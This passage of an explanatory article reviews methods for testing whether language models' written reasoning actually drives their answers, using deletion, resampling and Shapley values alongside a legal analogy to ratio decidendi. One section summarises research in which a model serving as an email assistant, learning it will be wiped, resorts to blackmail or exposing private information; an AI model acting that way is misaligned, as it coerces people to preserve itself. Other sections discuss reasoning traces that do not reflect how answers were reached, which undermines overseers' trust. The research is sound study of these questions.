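*s*ᵢ = log P(*a* | *q*, *r*) − log P(*a* | *q*, *r*⁽ⁱ⁾)

Here *r* is the original reasoning and *r*⁽ⁱ⁾ is the reasoning with step *i* replaced and the later steps rewritten. If the probability of "No" falls from 0.90 to 0.30, the score is ln(0.90/0.30) = ln 3, or about 1.1. A score of 3 means the original answer is about 20 times less likely than before.

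The score depends on the ratio of the two probabilities, so a fall from 1% to 0.01% scores 4.6 even though the answer was already improbable. *Computation, Not Memory* (2026) shows how far a log-probability can move without affecting what a model does. An AI agent had to decide whether to move a file, and the researchers edited what its reasoning said about the file's state. When the file was locked, the edit raised the log-probability of the command to move it by 4.2 for one model, a factor of about 67, yet the model never issued that command in any of the edited runs. It is better to report both measures, because counting only changed decisions would have missed the effect, while reporting only log-probabilities would have made it sound decisive. A control edit that changed only upper and lower case had almost no effect, so the shift did not come merely from tampering with the text.

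Swaroop and colleagues compared three versions of their score. The first has the model rewrite the later steps, the second keeps them, and the third removes the step and everything after it. For a version of Mistral-7B trained only for accuracy, the average scores on school mathematics were 1.16, 1.10 and 3.95. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that combine everyday facts, they were 0.07, 0.03 and 0.21. The third version gives the highest scores because it also removes all the later steps, so its score can't be attributed to any single step.

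They then fine-tuned three models on runs in which the irrelevant fact had disrupted the reasoning. The main score rose by between 48% and 1,722%, depending on the model and the questions, with no significant loss of accuracy. In their worked example, the model is asked whether it would be unusual to play happy hardcore, an energetic style of dance music, at a funeral. All four steps of its reasoning scored zero before training, while the three steps it gave afterwards each scored about 3.

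The question itself says that funerals are sombre and rarely involve dancing, and that raves are energetic. The model could therefore recover almost anything the edit removed, just as it can recover the filing date in the shop case. So the zeros need not mean, as Swaroop and colleagues suggest, that the answer was predetermined and the reasoning a later justification. The higher scores after training are not clearly an improvement either, because they show that a stray fact now misleads the model, where a careful reader would have ignored it.

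Two details of the method also make the scores harder to interpret. When rewriting a step, the model is instructed to make the new sentence contradict the old one, so some of the supposedly irrelevant facts may work more like reversals. And to produce their training data, Swaroop and colleagues had two of the models rewrite the later steps with much more randomness than in the original run, to discourage a return to the old answer. Some of the drop in those scores may come from the randomness. Rewriting from the unaltered step under the same settings would show how much.

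### Resampling and counterfactual importance

The edits so far all put words into the model's reasoning or take them out. With resampling, the model supplies its own alternatives. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, used this to measure what they call the *counterfactual importance* of a sentence. For each sentence *S* in a chain of thought, they proceeded as follows:

1. Keep *S* and everything before it, have the model finish the reasoning 100 times, and record the answers.
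2. Keep only what comes before *S*, and have the model continue 100 times from there. Each run begins with a new sentence *T* in place of *S*.
3. Discard the runs in which *T* means much the same as *S*.
4. Compare the answers from the first step with those that remain from the second.

The third step matters because a model often writes the same thing again. If 80 of the 100 new runs restate the two-year limit in other words, those 80 don't show what happens without it. To filter out such runs, Bogdan and colleagues used a program that turns each sentence into a list of numbers, then scored how closely the replacement's list matched the original's. They kept replacements that scored below 0.8, the median in their data.

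For the comparison they used the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, or KL divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities departs from another. For each possible answer, one divides its probability without the sentence by its probability with the sentence, and takes the logarithm. The KL divergence is the average of these logarithms, weighted by the probabilities without the sentence. In symbols,

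importance(*S*) = Σ P′(*a*) × ln[P′(*a*) / P(*a*)]

where P′ gives the probabilities without *S*, P gives those with it, and the sum runs over all possible answers.

Suppose the model answers "No" in 90% of runs and "Yes" in 10% when it has written that the limit is two years. When it writes something different at that point, it answers "No" in 60% and "Yes" in 40%. The importance of the sentence is

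0.6 × ln(0.6/0.9) + 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.1) = −0.243 + 0.555 ≈ 0.31

The KL divergence would be zero if the two sets of answers were identical. It is never negative, so it does not show which answer the sentence made more likely. Exchanging the two sets changes the result to about 0.23. If an answer appears without the sentence but never with it, the formula divides by zero, so the experimenter has to add a small amount to the counts. For a question with two answers, the difference in the probability of "No", here 0.30, is easier to interpret, but the KL divergence is more useful when there are many possible answers.

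Bogdan and colleagues applied the method to 20 chains of thought from a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model, on math problems that it solved between a quarter and three-quarters of the time. One problem asks how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model initially reasoned that five digits at four bits each make 20. The correct answer is 19, because the leading 6 is 110 in binary, only three digits. In the thirteenth sentence, the model set out to convert the number to decimal first, and the share of runs that reached the correct answer rose sharply.

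The truncation test misses this sentence. If the model has to answer immediately after deciding to convert the number, it has not yet done the conversion, so the decision appears to have had no effect. Across all 20 chains, truncation gave the highest scores to calculations, while resampling gave them to plans and to sentences in which the model doubted or revised its earlier work. This is probably the main reason researchers now let the model continue after the cut, which *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026) describes as the standard tool for such questions.

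Resampling works poorly when the model would write the same thing at that point in almost every run, because the filter then leaves few replacements to compare. Bogdan and colleagues warn that the estimates become unreliable with fewer than about ten replacements. In the shop case, a model that knows the law may state the two-year limit 98 times out of 100, so the rule that decides the case would be the hardest step to test. The filter may also discard the few runs that state a different limit, since "the limit is two years" and "the limit is three years" differ by one word and could easily count as the same sentence.

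The chains in the study averaged 144 sentences, so 100 new runs from each sentence would require more than 14,000 runs for a single answer.

A high score also does not make a sentence irreplaceable. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* compared continuing from points in a chain of thought with starting again from scratch, given the same total amount of computation. In only 1 of 178 comparisons did the reasoning have a value that a fresh start could not match. This should caution anyone hoping to find the one sentence that makes a problem solvable. It matters less for the inversion test, which concerns what produced the answer in a particular run. Similarly, the grounds a court gave for a judgment remain its grounds even if it might have reached the same judgment by another route.

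### On-policy and off-policy edits

An edit is *on-policy* if the model could plausibly have written the new text at that point, and *off-policy* if not. A model's "policy" is its tendency to produce one continuation rather than another. Resampled sentences are on-policy because the model generates them, while handwritten ones usually are not.

Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) tested how much this matters in *Thought Branches*. In their main scenario, a model working as a company's email assistant learns from the messages that an executive plans to wipe it that afternoon and is having an affair. Some models respond with blackmail. The researchers inserted sentences that might discourage this, expressing doubt, raising an ethical concern or proposing an alternative, and measured how the rate of blackmail changed. They did the same in a second scenario, where the model might expose the private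 information to others.

The inserted sentences came from four sources. The researchers wrote some themselves, took some from other models' reasoning, and took others from the same model's reasoning in different runs. Only the fourth group was on-policy. For that group, they had the model generate many possible next sentences at the point of insertion and kept those with the intended meaning.

The effects of the handwritten and borrowed sentences clustered near zero. The resampled sentences had much larger effects, and in some cases eliminated the blackmail or the exposure. The researchers chose the most influential positions for their edits, but random positions gave a similar pattern.

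They also examined the 128 characters on either side of each insertion, and recorded whether the model carried on regardless, acknowledged the new sentence without changing course, or changed its plan:

| Source of the sentence | No effect: blackmail | No effect: exposure | Acknowledged: blackmail | Acknowledged: exposure | Plan changed: blackmail | Plan changed: exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
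| Handwritten | 24.5% | 14.0% | 10.7% | 7.5% | 64.7% | 78.5% |
| Another model | 26.1% | 25.7% | 9.7% | 3.8% | 64.2% | 70.5% |
| Same model, different run | 27.6% | 17.8% | 10.3% | 4.5% | 62.0% | 77.8% |
| Resampled | 11.4% | 7.1% | 21.1% | 5.5% | 67.4% | 87.4% |

The model ignored resampled sentences about half as often as handwritten ones. But in the blackmail scenario it changed its plan almost equally often in all four groups, so these local reactions cannot explain the large difference in final behaviour. One example suggests a partial explanation. After the handwritten sentence "But wait, is this really the right approach?", the model's reasoning moved from the executive's passcode to exploiting the affair. That counts as a changed plan, but the change was toward blackmail, and changes in opposite directions could cancel out across many runs.

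Macar and colleagues also had an AI agent write sentences while it could see how probable the model found them, and those still had less effect than the resampled ones. Wording therefore does not seem to be the only reason off-policy sentences have less effect. A sentence may also need to fit the particular thought it interrupts, as "However, that's speculative" does after a far-fetched plan to use the passcode.

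The pattern was different in mathematics, where the model ignored handwritten sentences only 9.2% of the time and resampled ones 32.3% of the time. Handwritten edits are therefore not always too weak to matter. The sentences in the blackmail experiment were also mostly general prompts to reconsider, whereas a changed date or legal rule gives the model new information. The algebra results of Lanham and colleagues show that edits of that kind can change many answers.

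The reversal that Wambaugh's test requires is often a sentence the model would never write. After listing dates 29 months apart, a competent model will almost never conclude that the customer filed in time. The experimenter can sample a few hundred alternatives and look for one that makes the reversed claim. If there is none, the experimenter has to write the reversal by hand. It then makes sense to compare it with a handwritten paraphrase of the original step, so that both versions contain text the model did not produce. A small effect still calls for caution, because the model may have disregarded the reversed sentence as out of place or returned to the original claim a few lines later.

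### Matching the edit to the question

The table adds paraphrase to the four main edits because it serves as a control for the others.

| Question | Edit | Example from the shop case | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the model reach the answer without this step? | Deletion, or replacement with an irrelevant fact | Remove the filing date | The model finds the same information in the question, so a step it used appears idle |
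| Would the answer change if the model accepted the opposite? | Reversal | "The claim was filed in time" | The new sentence has an influence that the original never had, or the model corrects it |
| Does the model calculate from this particular value? | Error insertion | Change the filing year to 2022 | The model copies a stated answer or notices the mistake |
| Did it matter that the model wrote this and not something else it might have written? | Resampling, keeping only replacements with a different meaning | Have the model write on from just before the two-year limit | The model nearly always writes the same step, leaving too few alternatives |
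| Does the effect come from the meaning or from the wording? | Paraphrase, as a control | "Claimants have 24 months to file" | The rewording removes expressions of doubt that helped the model |

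## Deleting steps one at a time

In *When AI Shows Its Work, Is It Actually Working?*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) come closest to running the removal version of Wambaugh's test on language models. They delete each sentence of a model's reasoning in turn and check whether the answer changes. The method requires only sending text to a model and reading the reply, so it works on commercial models whose internals outsiders cannot inspect.

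### The procedure

The prompt asks the model to work through a question step by step. A program splits the reply into sentences, discards any shorter than 15 characters, and skips replies with fewer than two steps. For a chain of *n* steps, Basu and Chakraborty then query the same model another 2*n* + 3 times:

1. They remove one step and ask for an answer based on the others, repeating this for every step. *Necessity* is the share of steps whose removal changes the answer.
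2. They show the model one step alone, again repeating this for every step. *Sufficiency* is the share of steps that recover the original answer by themselves.
3. They shuffle the steps three times and record how often the new order changes the answer.

They combine the first two results in a score, which they call SLRC:

score = necessity × (1 − sufficiency)

The score runs from 0 to 1. It is high when removing a step usually changes the answer and a single step is rarely enough to recover it.

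In the shop case, suppose the model does not know the time limit in the place where the customer fell, and gives these replies:

| Step | Answer without this step | Answer from this step alone |
|---|---|---|
| The fall happened on 3 March 2021 | No | Yes |
| The customer filed on 10 August 2023 | No | Yes |
| The limit is two years | Yes | No |
| More than two years had passed | No | Yes |

The original answer was "No". Only removing the third step changes it, so necessity is 1/4. Only the third step is enough by itself to recover it, so sufficiency is also 1/4. The score is 0.25 × 0.75, or about 0.19. Shuffling the steps should change nothing, because the four statements support "No" in any order.

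The individual results are more useful than the score. They correctly identify the time limit as the step that decided the case, whereas the score averages it with three steps that the model could reconstruct from the question. Adding four more restatements of the dates to the reasoning would have lowered the score to about 0.11, although the time limit would have mattered just as much. An earlier version of the paper sorted results using thresholds of 30% for necessity and 50% for sufficiency. This chain falls below both, so it would have been categorized as "Random Guess". *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) notes that most research on faithfulness evaluates a model or a whole response rather than particular steps. Basu and Chakraborty collect results for each step but report averages as their headline figures.

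### Sixteen models, six tasks

Basu and Chakraborty tested 16 commercial and open models through online services, with up to 500 examples per task. The tasks were judging whether a film review is positive or negative, solving school mathematics problems, sorting news articles into four topics, and answering medical, common-sense and science questions. Not every model completed every task. Some often answered without showing any steps, including GPT-OSS-120B, which gave usable reasoning for only 52% of the medical questions. An earlier round with ten models cost only about $80 in total.

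The models tested date from early 2026 or before, so their percentages may not hold for current ones. For most of the models tested, removing a step rarely changed the answer. GPT-5.4 had a necessity of 0.1% on film reviews and 8.8% on mathematics. Claude Opus 4.6 ranged from 1.7% on medical questions to 14.8% on film reviews. Kimi-K2.5 had a necessity of 1.4% on mathematics but 39% on news topics. Two DeepSeek-R1 models were much higher, at 83% and 84% on news topics. On film reviews, OpenAI's o4-mini recovered its answer from a single step only 1.6% of the time, so its score there is almost equal to its necessity.

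Basu and Chakraborty also compare accuracy with and without written reasoning, and describe three patterns. In the first, individual steps matter, and removing one often changes the answer. In the second, reasoning improves accuracy but no single step makes much difference. In the third, neither the reasoning as a whole nor any single step helps.

The middle pattern deserves more attention than the paper's label for low-necessity reasoning, "decorative", suggests. A model may need its reasoning but not any single sentence of it, for instance because another sentence makes the same point. *Fragile Thoughts* (Aravindan and Kejriwal, 2026) found that skipping steps reduced models' accuracy by 15%, and that larger models were less affected by some kinds of damage to their reasoning. This is consistent with capable models filling in a missing step that they would otherwise have used.

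The comparison with no reasoning also has to be sound. Kimi-K2.5 has a recorded accuracy of 0% when it judges film reviews without reasoning, but guessing between the two possible answers would give about 50%. It is far more likely that the program failed to obtain or read Kimi's replies than that Kimi misjudged every review. If so, the apparent benefit of reasoning on that task is a measurement error.

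### Scores that guessing would produce

The 1.6% for o4-mini raises the same suspicion. A model that ignored the step and guessed would match its original answer about half the time. To match it only 1.6% of the time, o4-mini would have had to contradict itself on nearly every review, even though it could still read the review.

Missing or unreadable replies are a better explanation. According to the Methods section, the program takes the last sentiment word in a reply as the answer, but the section gives no rule for a reply without one. If a blank reply counts as a different answer, it raises necessity and lowers sufficiency. A model that returned nothing would then have a necessity of 100% and a sufficiency of 0%, and get the highest possible score.

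OpenAI's o4-mini can return an empty reply if its hidden reasoning uses up the output limit. The setting for that limit, "max_completion_tokens", covers both the hidden reasoning and the visible reply. A thread on OpenAI's user forum, *O4-mini returns empty response because reasoning token used all the completion token*, describes this problem. Basu and Chakraborty used this setting for o4-mini, so a low limit could have produced many blank replies. They offer the raw replies on request, and counting the blanks would show whether it did.

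Random answers cause a similar problem. With four options, a model that guesses changes its answer 75% of the time when a step is removed, and recovers it 25% of the time from a single step. Its score is 0.75 × 0.75, or 0.56, which looks like strong dependence on the reasoning. The table compares this benchmark with some of the published results. The first column of percentages is 100% minus necessity, and the scores are calculated from the published rates.

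| Model and task | Same answer with one step removed | Same answer from one step alone | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing among four options | 25% | 25% | 0.56 |
| GPT-5.4, film reviews | 99.9% | 98.2% | 0.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, medicine | 98.3% | 88.9% | 0.00 |
| Kimi-K2.5, news topics | 61.0% | 61.0% | 0.15 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, news topics | 24.2% | 24.7% | 0.57 |
| Nemotron-Ultra, medicine | 26.8% | 24.1% | 0.56 |
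| DeepSeek-R1 (32B), news topics | 16.9% | 32.2% | 0.56 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (70B), news topics | 16.0% | 20.0% | 0.67 |
| Six small models, mathematics | 45% | 14% | 0.47 |

A model that depends on its steps should recover its answer much more often when given all but one of them than when given only one. The small models do so on mathematics, which is the study's most convincing evidence of step dependence. Gemini and Nemotron do not, and their results almost exactly match guessing. Nemotron's accuracy on the medical questions was 26%, close to the 25% expected by chance.

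The DeepSeek results are stranger. Both models got about 80% of the news topics right in their original runs, so they could do the task. But they returned to their original answers less often when they had nearly all of their reasoning than when they had a single sentence of it, and with nearly all of it they did worse than chance. Missing replies could produce this pattern, but it is hard to see how a model's reliance on its reasoning could.

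Basu and Chakraborty found one such error themselves. Their program for reading news topics initially searched for the word "world" before the other categories, and found it in phrases like "real-world implications". It therefore recorded 475 of Claude's 497 answers as "World", whichever topic Claude had chosen. Claude's measured accuracy was 27% and its necessity 73%, but after the correction these became 86% and 3.5%. Gemini's published figures on the same task, 36% and 76%, are much closer to Claude's before the correction than after it.

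A control run would catch most of these errors. The original answer comes from a prompt that asks the model to think through the problem, while the later prompts supply the reasoning and ask for a verdict. The control would use the later prompt with every step in place and in order, which none of the 2*n* + 3 queries does. If the answer changed 70% of the time in that control, a necessity of 73% would be very little evidence that the deleted steps mattered.

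*Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?* (Xin, 2026) shows how much the scoring method can affect a model's measured dependence on a step. A model tracks four lettered boxes through a series of swaps and writes down the arrangement after each one. Xin replaces one arrangement with a different valid one and lets the model continue. The answer that follows from the false arrangement is known, so Xin can distinguish runs that follow the edit from runs that fail in other ways. A Llama model with three billion parameters followed the edit in 29% of runs, returned to the correct sequence in 2%, made another error in 15%, and gave no readable answer in 54%. Counting every failure to reach the correct answer as dependence on the edited step would have given 98% instead of 29%.

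### Why one step is so often enough

The low scores also need careful interpretation, even where the program read the replies correctly. When Basu and Chakraborty test a step from the reasoning about a film review, they tell the model to judge "based ONLY on" that step, but then show it the whole review. GPT-5.4 could call a review that reads "very, very slow" negative with any step or none. A sufficiency of 98% on this task therefore shows mainly that GPT-5.4 can judge film reviews. A question-only baseline would show whether the step adds anything.

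Some steps also reveal the answer. In one mathematics problem, a farmer has 16 eggs, uses seven, and sells the rest at $2 each. Claude solves it in two steps: nine eggs remain, and 9 × $2 = $18. If the experimenter removes the first step, the second still contains the answer. With only the second removed, the model just has to double nine. The answer therefore stays the same after either deletion. Garcia's experiments, in which small models copied a stated answer regardless of the reasoning before it, show how strong this effect can be.

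*Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) looks for the shortest set of steps that is both sufficient and *attainable*. The second requirement deals with steps that state the answer. "The answer is 18" would be sufficient alone, since the model can copy it, but on a hard problem the model could not reach that step without the preceding work. Measuring sufficiency for sets of steps also suits arguments that need several premises together.

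With o4-mini, Basu and Chakraborty could edit only the visible explanation, not the hidden reasoning that came before it and may have determined the answer. OpenAI's developer guide, *Reasoning models*, explains that such models produce reasoning tokens in addition to their visible output. OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models, notes that OpenAI's o-series, which includes o4-mini, does not return those tokens.

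o4-mini could also reason privately again before answering each later query. It should therefore have been able to recover the sentiment of a short review almost every time, which makes the 1.6% even less plausible. For any model that reasons privately, low necessity would show only that the answer did not depend on a sentence of the explanation, not that the model reached the answer without reasoning. In the legal analogy, the experimenter is editing the published opinion while the judge keeps private notes and can write new ones.

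Basu and Chakraborty also offer a theorem that treats their score as an estimator of a causal effect, meaning a calculation from data that approximates the effect's true size. The theorem assumes that the model runs at *temperature* 0, a setting that makes it always pick the most probable token, so that a changed answer must come from the edit and not from chance. This assumption is doubtful for o4-mini, the model with the most striking result. Basu and Chakraborty ran it on Microsoft's Azure service, and Microsoft lists temperature among the settings that its reasoning models do not support. The theorem also cannot correct errors in the data. If the program records a blank reply as a changed answer, the calculation will attribute that change to the deleted step.

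### Where in the chain the effect fades

Necessity treats every position in the chain alike. In *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026) asked whether later steps matter less than earlier ones. They inserted an error into one step, removed everything after it, and measured how far the model's preference for the correct answer fell.

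Their measure starts from the model's *logits*, the raw scores it gives to candidate tokens before turning them into probabilities. The margin is the score of the correct answer minus the score of its strongest rival, divided by a typical spread of scores for that model so that different models are comparable. The effect of an error is then the percentage fall in this margin:

effect = 100 × (margin with the original chain − margin with the error) / |margin with the original chain|

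If the margin falls from 4 to 1, the effect is 75. If it rises from 4 to 6, the effect is −50, which means the error made the model favour the correct answer more strongly.

Ye and colleagues tested three models with 6.7 to 9 billion parameters on 100 examples from each of three tasks. They define the *reasoning horizon* as the position after the first step where an error has the largest average effect. They place it 70–85% of the way through the chain and suggest that developers could cut the remaining 15–30% with little loss.

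The paper's own table does not support a range of 70% to 85%, since only three of its nine results fall within it. The peak came at step 5 or 6 of 8 on mathematics, at step 9 or 11 of 12 on a bracket-matching task, and at step 11 or 16 of 16 on logic puzzles. For two of the models, the peak on the logic puzzles was the last step, so there were no later steps to delete.

The design also makes the horizon hard to interpret, because the experiment removes all the steps after each error. As Ye and colleagues acknowledge, a small effect at a late step may mean that the model does not rely on that step, or that the earlier steps were already enough. A large effect near the end may occur simply because the last steps of a calculation often contain a figure close to the answer, and a model that has to reply at once may copy the false one. The horizon marks where an error does the most damage when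 the model must answer immediately. An experiment that kept or rewrote the later steps could find it at a different step.

In one of their results, the Gemma model solved 99% of the logic puzzles, but the average effect of an error was −52.5, meaning that damaging its reasoning strengthened its preference for the correct answer on average. This is useful for anyone who runs a deletion test, because a count of changed answers would have shown no effect here and missed that the text was influencing the model in an unexpected direction.

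### Steps written after the answer has settled

A step may also have little effect because the model has already settled on its answer. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, looked for such steps in nine open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, on seven sets of reasoning problems. At the end of each step, they used the *logit lens*, which translates a model's internal activity into probabilities for the next token. They counted the model as committed once the correct answer had a probability above 30%, and compared this with whether the text had stated the answer yet.

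The two agreed on 61.9% of steps on average. In the remaining steps, Li and colleagues' detectors flagged about 168,000 mismatches. The most common kind, at 58.0%, was a step during which the internal signal hardly changed. They call these steps "confabulated", though they add that such a step might still serve a function that their method cannot detect.

The word is too strong for what the comparison shows. A mathematician who knows the answer may still write out the proof before stating it, and the lines of that proof contain nothing false. The agreement figure would still count them as mismatches.

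The experiments that altered the text are better evidence on whether the model's answer depended on the steps. Li and colleagues replaced the text of steps that only the "confabulated" detector had flagged. Accuracy changed by 0.2 percentage points, which is indistinguishable from chance, while replacing neighbouring or random steps hurt accuracy more. When they instead cut the chain at one of the flagged steps and had the model answer, accuracy was 7.8 points higher than after a cut at a random step. That comparison is less convincing, because steps written after the model has settled on an answer tend to come late, and a late cut leaves more of the reasoning in place.

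Both tests used steps that triggered only one detector, but 68% of the flagged steps in an audit triggered more than one, and the results may not hold for those. Still, they suggest that much of the text written after the answer has settled can change without consequence, and that average necessity over a long chain will be low even if the model depended heavily on a few early steps. Readers could not reliably identify the idle steps. When Li and colleagues gave three language models only the written reasoning, the models put 82% of the cases they inspected in a different category.

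Li and colleagues also found that written reasoning tended to improve accuracy most where the text and the internal signal agreed least. The correlation was moderate (−0.42) and depended heavily on one set of planning problems. This finding is compatible with Basu and Chakraborty's middle pattern, in which the reasoning as a whole helps although most single steps do not.

### Training as an explanation

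Basu and Chakraborty attribute the differences between models largely to *reinforcement learning*, a form of training that rewards a model for good results. On their account, models trained this way to reason come to depend on the steps they write. This is plausible, because rewarding correct answers also rewards reasoning that helps produce them. But the evidence is weak, partly because some of the highest scores may come from missing replies.

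Basu and Chakraborty inferred how xAI's models were trained from the models' behaviour, which is circular because the training is supposed to explain that behaviour. Their DeepSeek-R1 models are versions of Qwen and Llama that DeepSeek fine-tuned to imitate the output of the model it had trained with reinforcement learning, not that model itself. Comparing models from different companies also cannot isolate the effect of the training method, because the models differ in size, data and much else.

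Li and colleagues made a more informative comparison by matching three of these imitation models with Qwen2.5 models of the same size and design. Agreement between the text and the internal signal barely changed at 7 billion parameters, rose by 5.6 percentage points at 14 billion and fell by 10.6 at 32 billion. Most of that fall came from a single set of questions. The comparison measures when the answer settles, not whether it depends on the steps, but it gives no sign of a consistent benefit from the training.

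Xin measured dependence directly in Qwen3 models before and after the later training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. In models with at least four billion parameters, the two versions followed an edited step at rates less than three percentage points apart, counting only problems where the model's own steps had been correct up to the edit. The gap was large at 1.7 billion parameters, where the trained version was also much better at the task. Across all 25 models, the rate of following edits had a correlation of 0.99 with the ability to track the boxes.

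Xin's paper appeared in October 2026, but it tests older open models of up to 14 billion parameters on one artificial task, with Qwen3's extended reasoning mode turned off. It therefore does not rule out that reinforcement learning affects models that reason at length. It does show that two models can differ greatly in how much they depend on their steps just because one is better at the task.

The task also matters. In Basu and Chakraborty's study, small models had an average necessity of 55% on school mathematics, while most of the large commercial models were below 11%. Xin found the opposite trend. The largest Qwen3 models followed an edited step 97–100% of the time, and the smallest only 16–18%. The two results are compatible because a large model can solve many school problems without written steps, but no model in Xin's study could follow four or more swaps without them. In that condition,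 the capable models were right about 4% of the time, the rate expected from guessing among 24 arrangements.

*Ceiling of a Task* (2026) gives a theoretical reason for this. It proves that on *maximally serial* tasks, the extreme case of problems that a model must work through in sequence, a model's accuracy depends entirely on the content of its chain of thought. Training can change what the model writes, but no training can keep it accurate without the reasoning. Differences in training could therefore matter most on tasks like judging a film review, where a model can answer without written steps but may still use them. A test of the effect of reinforcement learning would need matched models, a range of tasks from both groups, and a separate count of unreadable replies.

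## When two reasons would each have been enough

Deleting one step at a time can miss a reason that the model relied on, because another reason in the same text may be enough to produce the answer by itself. Having more than one sufficient reason is called *overdetermination*. Lawyers encountered this problem long before language models existed, and it is the best-known objection to Wambaugh's test.

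### Alternative grounds in a judgment

Suppose a builder sues a customer for payment. The court dismisses the claim because the builder filed it after the time limit and because the parties never signed the contract that the law requires. The judge writes that either reason would have been enough.

A reader applying Wambaugh's test first supposes that late claims can proceed. The builder still loses, because there is no signed contract. The reader then restores the time limit and supposes that the law does not require a signature. The builder loses again, because the claim is late. The decision could have been the same each time, so both grounds are dicta under the test. The case is then a precedent for neither, although the court had no other reason for dismissing the claim.

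Lord Simonds made this objection in the House of Lords in *Jacobs v London County Council* (1950). If the right test were whether the decision would have been the same without the disputed proposition, he wrote, "a case which ex facie [on its face] decided two things would decide nothing". The test he rejected was much older than Wambaugh's book. In *Ratio Decidendi* (1989), Lücke quotes Chief Justice Vaughan, who held in 1673 that an opinion had no judicial force if the court could have reached the same judgment with "no such, or a contrary, opinion". Vaughan's wording covers both removing and reversing the opinion, and both versions of the test fail when a decision has two sufficient grounds.

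Wambaugh confined the test to cases that turn on a single point. That restriction avoids the wrong result in the builder's case, but only by excluding that case from the test. It also means the reader has to know how many points a case turned on before applying the test, which is a large part of what the reader wanted to find out. In *Precedent in English Law*, Rupert Cross argued that this restriction, together with the instruction to frame the proposition carefully, takes away most of the test's value for finding the ratio. He thought it was still useful for showing what is *not* ratio. Even that use depends on the restriction, because when a case has two sufficient grounds, the test rules out propositions that courts treat as binding.

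Courts generally treat both grounds as binding, each as a separate ratio. Lord Simonds saw no justification for treating a reason as a dictum because the judge had also given another. Gageler and Lim, in *Collective Irrationality and the Doctrine of Precedent* (2014), cite a 1907 decision that if a court declares a ground "distinct and sufficient", a later court cannot dismiss it as a dictum just because another ground, "standing alone", might also have settled the case.

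This rule leaves the judge some discretion. In *Behrens v Bertram Mills Circus Ltd* (1957), Mr Justice Devlin agreed that two reasons for a decision both bind, but added that a judge may give a further reason without wanting it to have the full authority of precedent, perhaps because the judge is not quite convinced by it. Later courts have to work out what the judge intended. The rule is also open to abuse. The Law Project's *Ratio decidendi and obiter dictum* quotes a worry from a later edition of Cross's book that a judge could create twenty new legal rules by stating twenty propositions and claiming to rest the decision on each.

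Gageler and Lim trace part of the difficulty to two views of what makes reasoning unnecessary. On one view, a proposition belongs to the ratio if the judge treated it as a necessary step in the reasoning the judge actually followed. On the other, a proposition is unnecessary if the outcome would have been the same had the judge decided that issue the opposite way. This second view is close to Wambaugh's test and needs a special exception for alternative grounds. Lord Justice Thesiger relied on the first view in an 1879 passage quoted in *The Rule of Law in Our Case-Law* (1938). He accepted that an earlier judge could have decided a case without ruling on the disputed point, but held that the judge "did rest his judgment" on it.

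Lawyers can therefore settle the matter by reading what the court said about its own reasons, but an experimenter cannot rely on a model's statements in the same way, because a model may write that either ground would be enough without having used either. The experiment is meant to find out whether to believe such statements.

### Deleting both grounds

Suppose a model reads the builder's file and writes down that the builder filed too late and that nobody signed a contract. The experimenter then has the model answer using only the question and these two findings, so that it cannot check the facts in the file again. The experimenter runs each version 100 times. The figures in this example are invented.

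| Steps left in the reasoning | Runs that answer "Dismissed" |
|---|---|
| Lateness and missing contract | 96 |
| Missing contract only | 94 |
| Lateness only | 95 |
| Neither | 31 |

Deleting the lateness step lowers the rate by 0.02, and deleting the contract step by 0.01. With 100 runs of each version, chance typically moves such a difference by about 0.03, so neither deletion has a detectable effect. Deleting both steps lowers the rate by 0.65, far more than chance would explain. Someone who tested only the single deletions would have wrongly concluded that the model's answer did not depend on these steps.

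The experimenter can also test each ground after removing the other. Lateness then raises the rate from 0.31 to 0.95, an effect of 0.64, and the missing contract raises it from 0.31 to 0.94, an effect of 0.63. This test corresponds to the legal question of whether one ground alone could support the decision.

Reversing one step at a time hides the same effect. If the experimenter changes "the builder filed too late" to "the builder filed in time", the missing contract still defeats the claim. Reversing both steps would expose the effect, but it would also give the model two new reasons to allow the claim. Deleting both steps is better here because a change in the answer is then easier to attribute to the loss of the original reasons.

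Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, argues that this problem affects experiments on neural networks in general. Most such experiments use a counterfactual definition of causation, in which something is a cause if the result would have been different without it. When two causes would each have been enough, removing just one doesn't change the result, so the experiment misses both.

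Mueller identifies a second problem, that this kind of dependence need not carry through a chain of events. Suppose that deleting the lateness step makes the model write a longer passage about the contract, and that the answer depends on that passage, but that the answer stays the same when the lateness step is deleted. An experimenter who establishes the two links separately therefore cannot assume that the lateness step matters to the answer.

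Joint deletion shows that the two steps mattered as a pair and that the model could use either of them, but it does not show which the model used in the original run. The model may have combined them, or it may have settled on "Dismissed" because of the lateness and not used the missing contract at all. Both possibilities are compatible with the same four counts. Thesiger could distinguish what a judge did rely on from what the judge might have relied on because the judge stated the reasons in the judgment, but we cannot make that distinction here by deleting text.

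### Dividing the effect between the steps

An experimenter may still want one number for each step. *Shapley values*, which come from game theory, were designed to divide a joint payoff fairly among the players who produced it. Here the steps are the players and the rise in the probability of "Dismissed" is the payoff. The experimenter adds the steps one at a time to an empty chain of thought, in every possible order, and averages how much each step raises the probability when added.

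With two steps there are only two orders. If lateness comes first, it raises the probability from 0.31 to 0.95, a gain of 0.64. If it comes second, it raises the probability from 0.94 to 0.96, a gain of 0.02. The same calculation for the missing contract gives 0.63 and 0.01. The Shapley values are therefore

lateness: (0.64 + 0.02) / 2 = 0.33

missing contract: (0.63 + 0.01) / 2 = 0.32

They add up to 0.65, the effect of deleting both steps. The single deletions added up to only 0.03, because each measured what one step adds after the other has already produced nearly all of the effect.

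For *n* steps, the Shapley value of step *i* is

*φ*ᵢ = Σ [|*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*!] × [*v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*)]

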